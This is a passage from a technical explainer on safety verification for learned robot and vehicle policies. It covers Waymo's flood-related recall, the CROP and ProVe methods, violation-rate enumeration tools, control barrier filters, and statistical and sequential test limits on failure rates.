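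On public roads, the restriction depends on recognising when it applies. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

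A month later, another empty Waymo vehicle got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and the company halted its service there (Claims Journal, 2026). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that the flooding began before the authorities had sent a flash flood advisory. The company added that such alerts are only one of its sources of weather information. It did not answer the newspaper's question about what a vehicle would do if a burst water main caused the flooding.

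A rule such as "do not drive where flooding is likely" refers to conditions in the world. To apply it, Waymo has to define it in terms of alerts, forecasts and map areas, which can miss a flood just as a lidar can miss a glass door. A stricter restriction would miss fewer floods but keep the vehicles off dry roads more often.

### Referring to a second perception system

An engineer can also write a property in terms of another system's output. Suppose a separate detector D looks for people. The property could then be

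D reports a person within 2 m ⇒ speed ≤ 0.3 m/s.

Using a detector avoids having to describe a person in pixels. The detector can be a small network attached to one of the policy's later layers, so the verifier only has to analyse the last part of the policy.

If D uses a different sensor from the policy, the verifier also needs a description of which readings of the two sensors can occur together. Without one, it has to combine "D reports a person" with every possible input to the policy, and the policy could then satisfy the property only by always driving slowly. An engineer can avoid this by giving D's report to the policy as an extra input. The precondition is then that this input equals 1, and an ordinary verifier can check the property.

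The property still requires nothing when D misses someone. If D overlooks one person in a thousand and the robot meets 200 people a day, this happens about once every five days, even if the policy responds correctly to every detection. If D and the policy use the same camera, low sun can blind both at once. Engineers therefore need evidence of how often D fails before they call it "trusted". They can estimate the failure rate from recorded scenes, but they cannot prove it for all scenes, because a proof would require the formal description of a person that D was meant to replace.

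## Extending an incomplete specification and measuring what it misses

A simulator registers every collision, including those that no written property covers. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) note that earlier studies relied on three to five handwritten properties, such as "do not turn right if an obstacle is close on the right". Their method, CROP (Collection and Refinement of Online Properties), uses the collisions that occur during training to add properties for the situations in which the robot crashed.

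### From a collision to a property

When the robot drives forward and hits something, CROP takes the inputs from just before the collision and defines a small box in which each input i ranges from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ. For a lidar reading, the box extends only towards closer obstacles. The new property forbids driving forward for any input in the box.

Similar collisions would soon produce a very long list, so CROP merges boxes that forbid the same command. It keeps two boxes apart only if they differ by more than 0.1 in some input and at least one of them lies in a danger zone for that input, such as readings from 0 to 0.09. Otherwise it replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. (Taken literally, the printed pseudocode never adds a first property to the empty list, which is probably a slip.)

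CROP then draws 10,000 random inputs from each box and uses the share for which the policy selects the forbidden command as a penalty in the training reward. It empties its list of boxes at the start of every episode to keep the list short, so training leaves no specification to pass to a verifier. An engineer would have to save the boxes and check them separately.

### Comparison with handwritten properties

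Marzari and colleagues trained a simulated robot with 21 lidar beams and six commands, using penalties from either CROP or handwritten properties. They then used a formal verifier to check the trained policies against five handwritten properties. The table shows the percentage of each precondition on which the policies chose the forbidden command, averaged over ten training runs.

| Forbidden movement | Fixed obstacles, CROP | Fixed obstacles, handwritten | Moving obstacles, CROP | Moving obstacles, handwritten |
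|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Right | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Left | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Forward right | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Forward left | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 1.74 | 1.89 | 1.66 | 1.83 |

CROP did better on the forward and diagonal movements, and the handwritten properties did better on plain turns. The differences are small (0.03 to 0.14 percentage points), while the standard deviation between training runs was 0.07 to 0.2. Still, CROP did slightly better overall on a test made of handwritten properties, which should have favoured the policy that used them.

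The gap was much larger in a simulated environment that neither policy had seen in training. The CROP policy averaged 1.8 collisions there, compared with 84.9 for the policy trained on handwritten properties. But a third policy, trained with only a simple penalty for each collision, averaged 2.4, so most of the gap comes from the poor performance of the policy trained on handwritten properties. Episodes in this study continue after a collision, so a robot that keeps pushing against an obstacle can have many collisions in one episode.

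Marzari and colleagues also convert the lower violation rates during training into as many as 11,740 "fewer collisions". That number is a count of randomly drawn inputs for which the policy selected a forbidden command, not a count of crashes.

### What the collected boxes get wrong

CROP can learn only from collisions that happen in the simulator. If the simulated building has no stairs, no property will cover them. Adding a glass door to the simulator would not help much, because the robot's sensor readings at the door can match those at an open doorway, and the new property would then forbid the robot from moving forward at either.

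CROP also derives each property from the last command before a crash, which may not have been the mistake. In the dead-end passage described earlier, the TurtleBot3 makes its mistake one step before it hits a wall. At the step where it collides, every available command leads to a collision, so after enough crashes CROP would forbid all of them there without penalizing the earlier step. With moving obstacles, CROP could generate a property against standing still when something runs into a stationary robot.

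Merging can forbid safe commands. Suppose the robot crashed twice while driving forward, once with a reading of 0.04 on the front beam and 0.14 on the neighbouring beam, and once with readings of 0.12 and 0.05. The readings differ by less than 0.1 on both beams, so CROP merges the boxes. The merged box also contains the pair 0.12 and 0.14. Both readings are outside the danger zone, and driving forward may be safe there, but the policy now receives a penalty for it. A smaller merging threshold would reduce this problem but lengthen the list.

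### Violation rates

The penalty in CROP estimates a violation rate, the share of a precondition's volume on which the policy breaks the property. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced this measure and ProVe, a tool that computes it.

The small network used to explain exact search has the output y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Outputs of at most −0.5 are forbidden. A yes-or-no check establishes only that the network can violate this rule. Calculating the area of the violating region also gives the violation rate, which is about 36%.

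ProVe finds such a rate by cutting the box into pieces and propagating intervals through each one. It stops cutting a piece once the bounds show that its inputs are all safe or all violations, and it cuts the remaining pieces again. In the example, one pass proves that every input with x₁ ≤ 0 is safe, and another proves that every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 is a violation. These pieces make up 50% and 12.5% of the box, so the rate is between 12.5% and 50%. More cuts narrow the range. ProVe stops at a chosen resolution, which for the TurtleBot3 was the precision of its lidar.

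Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate predicts failures on six aircraft collision-avoidance networks that all earned the maximum reward. They used only two properties, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. A network that satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties had a collision rate of 0.56%, so checking the two simple properties was nearly as informative as checking the full set. The researchers estimated collision rates by comparing each network's advice with the correct advice in a dataset of dangerous encounters, so the rates measure single decisions rather than the outcomes of simulated flights.

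Early in training on their robot tasks, policies had low violation rates because the robots had not learned the task and hardly moved. Late in training, the rates tended to rise again while success stayed high, apparently because the policies had learned shorter and riskier paths. An engineer can also track violation and success rates together to pick a version from before this late rise.

Corsi and colleagues go further and call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They support this with data from CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the system rarely encountered the violating inputs. The claim is not true in general. If violating inputs fill 1% of a precondition but make up half of the inputs a wall-following robot encounters there, half of its decisions there are wrong. The violation rate equals the probability of a wrong decision only if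 all inputs in the precondition are equally likely.

### Listing every violating input

Enumeration methods are designed to find where violations occur, not just their rate. The goal is to return the whole set {x ∈ X : f(x) is forbidden}, usually as a collection of boxes or other simple shapes.

Computing the violation rate exactly is #P-hard. NP problems involve deciding whether a set of constraints has a solution, while #P problems involve counting the solutions. The output of the 3SAT network described earlier equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs, each 0 or 1, make every clause true. If an engineer forbids that output, the violating inputs are the solutions, so counting violations also counts solutions. For continuous inputs, a steep step function in front of each one turns almost every value into 0 or 1. With n variables, each solution then takes up almost exactly 1/2ⁿ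 of the input volume, so the violation rate gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is still #P-hard when every clause has only two variables, even though fast algorithms can find a solution in that case.

Practical tools therefore find only part of the violating set. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares three of them. PREMAP computes guaranteed bounds, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe combine bounds with random sampling, so their results hold only with high probability. In the table, coverage is the share of the violating set that a tool found.

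| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (advice to climb or descend) | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.48% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.47% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.51% in 12 s | 75.63% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin (an aircraft joins a formation) | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.02% in 260 s | 90.08% in 66 s |

PREMAP's error was 0% throughout, and the sampling tools' errors ranged from 0.02% to 0.5%. For VCAS, an exact method found the last 9% but took 6,352 seconds, about 500 times as long as PREMAP.

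On Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe was ten times faster than PREMAP and missed less than half as much of the violating set. It still missed about a tenth of that set, and on CartPole and Lunar Lander every tool missed about a quarter. An input outside the listed regions may therefore still be a violation. This matters more to an engineer who wants to block every unsafe command than to one who wants to know where to collect more training data.

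### Filters that correct commands

The simplest way to use a list of violating regions is to check every input against it before the robot acts. Corsi and colleagues considered this for a robotic arm that takes about 0.01 s per movement. Their trained policies had violation rates low enough that searching the whole list took less time than one movement. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search took about 1.02 s, roughly 100 times as long as a movement. This check is therefore practical only for policies that are already fairly safe.

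*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* corrects commands instead of only checking them. As in CROP, the researchers save inputs that preceded collisions in training. They define a neighbourhood around each one and enumerate the part in which the policy is unsafe. The results go into a control barrier function, a function h that is positive as long as the robot is safe:

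h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d²,

where p is the robot's position, p_obs is the position of a detected obstacle, and d is a required distance. The value of d is the larger of a fixed threshold and a term calculated from the centre of an enumerated region. The filter requires that

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. So h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If the policy's command meets this condition, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise an optimisation program finds the smallest correction to the speed and turning rate that meets it.

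For a robot heading straight for an obstacle at distance D, the condition limits the speed to α(D² − d²)/(2D). With invented values of α = 1 per second and d = 0.3 m, the robot may drive at up to 0.46 m/s from a metre away, 0.16 m/s from half a metre, and not at all at 0.3 m. If the policy outputs 0.4 m/s at half a metre, the filter must reduce the speed by 0.24 m/s. Turning on the spot doesn't help at that instant because it leaves the distance unchanged. However, the paper's formula for the TurtleBot3 treats turning as sideways movement. This is correct for a point in front of the wheels but not for the robot's centre, which the motion model describes, so the filter might accept a turn when the robot should slow down.

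In simulation, the researchers tested policies trained with three algorithms on a TurtleBot3 among fixed obstacles and on a small boat. With the filter, no policy collided in 100 test runs, and success rates rose, partly because the corrections freed stuck robots. On a physical TurtleBot3, the filter raised the success rate over ten runs from 72.7% to 100% and reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to zero.

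These tests compare policies with and without the entire filter, so they don't show how much the enumerated regions contribute beyond keeping a fixed distance from detected obstacles. The filter also depends on p_obs, so it can't correct for a glass door that the lidar doesn't detect. The paper subtracts the enumerated unsafe regions from the neighbourhood and treats the rest as safe. Any unsafe region that the enumeration misses is then treated as safe, although the paper describes the procedure as conservative. Listing proven safe regions and treating everything else as unsafe would avoid this.

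### How much a clean test record proves

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, even when they follow a collision rate of 24.9%. As explained earlier, n independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate p. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The approximation is rough for ten runs, where the exact limit is 25.9%, still just above the old collision rate of 24.9%. If each of the three policies in the physical test made ten runs, the limit for all 30 together is 9.5%. The limit for the 100 runs in simulation is 3%.

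GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, extend this calculation to test records with failures. Their procedure needs no access to the network's weights, so a customer could use it on a policy that a supplier keeps secret. They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete its task or if its safety cost, which accumulates at unsafe steps, exceeds 100. With k failures in N episodes, the upper limit is the p that solves

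Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the calculation above. A policy passes if its limit is at most 5%.

The target is 90% confidence in the results for all nine noise settings together, so each setting gets a δ of 0.1/9, or about 0.011. When no failures occur in n episodes, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.5/n, which is still only 0.045% for 10,000 episodes.

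Without noise, only two of the 12 combinations of policy and task passed. In a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal, the best policy failed in 4.60% of episodes. That rate is below the threshold, but its upper limit of 5.10% is above it, so the policy did not pass. In a similar task with a simpler robot, one policy reached the goal in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 10.6% of them.

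The best policy in that second task also passed under bounded noise. GS and colleagues altered its inputs and commands by up to 0.06, and its upper limit stayed between 3.1% and 3.5% in all nine settings. But it failed in 38.9% of episodes with normally distributed noise of strength 0.05 on its inputs. The two scales are probably not comparable, because the normal noise is scaled to the range of each input. The bounded test also covers only the altered inputs that occurred during the episodes, whereas a proof of output stability covers every input within the noise bound.

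The robot can pass without avoiding every hazard, because each episode allows a safety cost of up to 100. When GS and colleagues lowered this maximum to 25, the average upper limit for the same policy under bounded noise rose from 3.3% to 47.5%.

### What the limit assumes about the tests

The limit applies to future runs only if they come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose a robot has completed 10,000 test runs without a failure, which gives a limit of 0.03%, but none of those runs led past a glass door. If 2% of its real missions do, and the robot always hits the glass, its true failure rate is at least 2%. More generally, if a share q of real missions involves situations missing from the tests, the failure rate can be as high as q + (1 − q)p, where p is the limit from the tests, and more test runs reduce only p.

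The runs must also be independent. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) reports 324 simulated missions without a collision. If the missions are treated as independent, the upper limit on the collision rate is 0.9%. But they took place on only 18 maps, and missions on the same map share its corridors and corners. If each map counts as a single test, the limit is 15.3%. The right figure for new maps probably lies between the two, and Korchi and Waga do not claim to have settled the wider risk.

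### Tests that can stop at any time

The 3/n limit also requires the tester to choose the number of runs in advance. A tester who recalculates the limit after every run and stops as soon as it is low enough has more than a 5% chance of approving a bad policy, because each recalculation gives the policy another chance to pass by luck. Sequential tests remain valid no matter when the tester stops.

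Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, give a simple example. The test tries to reject the hypothesis that, at every step, the robot has at least a 10% chance of ending up closer to an obstacle than predicted. A score starts at 1. After each step it is 1.05 times its previous value if the prediction held, and 0.55 times that value if it did not. If the chance is exactly 10%, the average factor is

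0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1,

and if the chance is higher, the average is below 1. So as long as the hypothesis is true, the score has no tendency to grow. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. If it does reach 20, the tester can reject the hypothesis.

This takes 62 consecutive error-free steps. A fixed-length test would need only 29, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05. The sequential test needs more steps because it tolerates errors along the way. With factors of 1.11 and 0, it would also need only 29 error-free steps, but a single error would permanently reduce the score to zero. Trakas and colleagues therefore average the scores from several pairs of factors.

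They use the test to adjust a safety filter while the robot is driving. The filter predicts the robot's next position and adds a margin in case the prediction is wrong. The robot starts with a large margin and switches to a smaller one once the test has certified it. The steps do not have to be independent, which is useful because each command affects the next state. But the method assumes that the initial margin is always sufficient and that the engineer knows how much the risk can increase after certification. The certified risk also applies to each step, so at 10%, a run of 300 steps could contain 30 errors larger than the margin, although such an error does not necessarily cause a collision.

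Korchi and Waga apply a sequential test to a robot's surroundings. The robot uses a conventional planner on a grid instead of a learned policy, and it may enter a cell only after certifying it as free. Each scan adds evidence about every visible cell. The program divides a permitted error of 5% per mission equally among all cells of the map, so the probability of wrongly certifying even one occupied cell during a mission is at most 5%. Each cell on a 512 × 512 map therefore needs strong evidence, which takes about three scans at the lowest noise level they tested and eleven at the highest. Over the 324 missions, the robot averaged 123 scans, while one that always scanned four times before moving averaged 224.

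The 5% bound assumes that noise is independent between scans. When Korchi and Waga gave each cell a persistent sensor error, repeated scans no longer averaged it out. The robot completed none of 54 missions, and it avoided collisions only because it stopped each time for lack of enough evidence or a usable route. The robot with four fixed scans completed 30 of the same 54 missions and collided in seven.

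### What each method lets an engineer claim

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Properties collected by CROP | Training penalised commands that had led to crashes | The simulator contains the relevant hazards; a verifier still has to check the finished policy |
| Violation rate of 0.1% | The policy breaks this property on 0.1% of the precondition's volume | None about frequency, because the rate does not show how often the robot meets these inputs |
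| Enumerated regions | The policy breaks the property in these regions, with certainty or with high probability depending on the tool | Inputs outside the regions may also be violations |
| Runtime filter | Corrected commands keep the robot at a set distance from detected obstacles | The sensors detect the obstacle, the motion model is accurate, and a safe command exists |
| 10,000 runs without a failure | With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.03% of runs fail | Runs are independent and resemble real use |
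| Sequential certificate | A stated risk is below its limit, whenever the test stops | The assumptions about noise, or about how quickly the risk can change, are correct |
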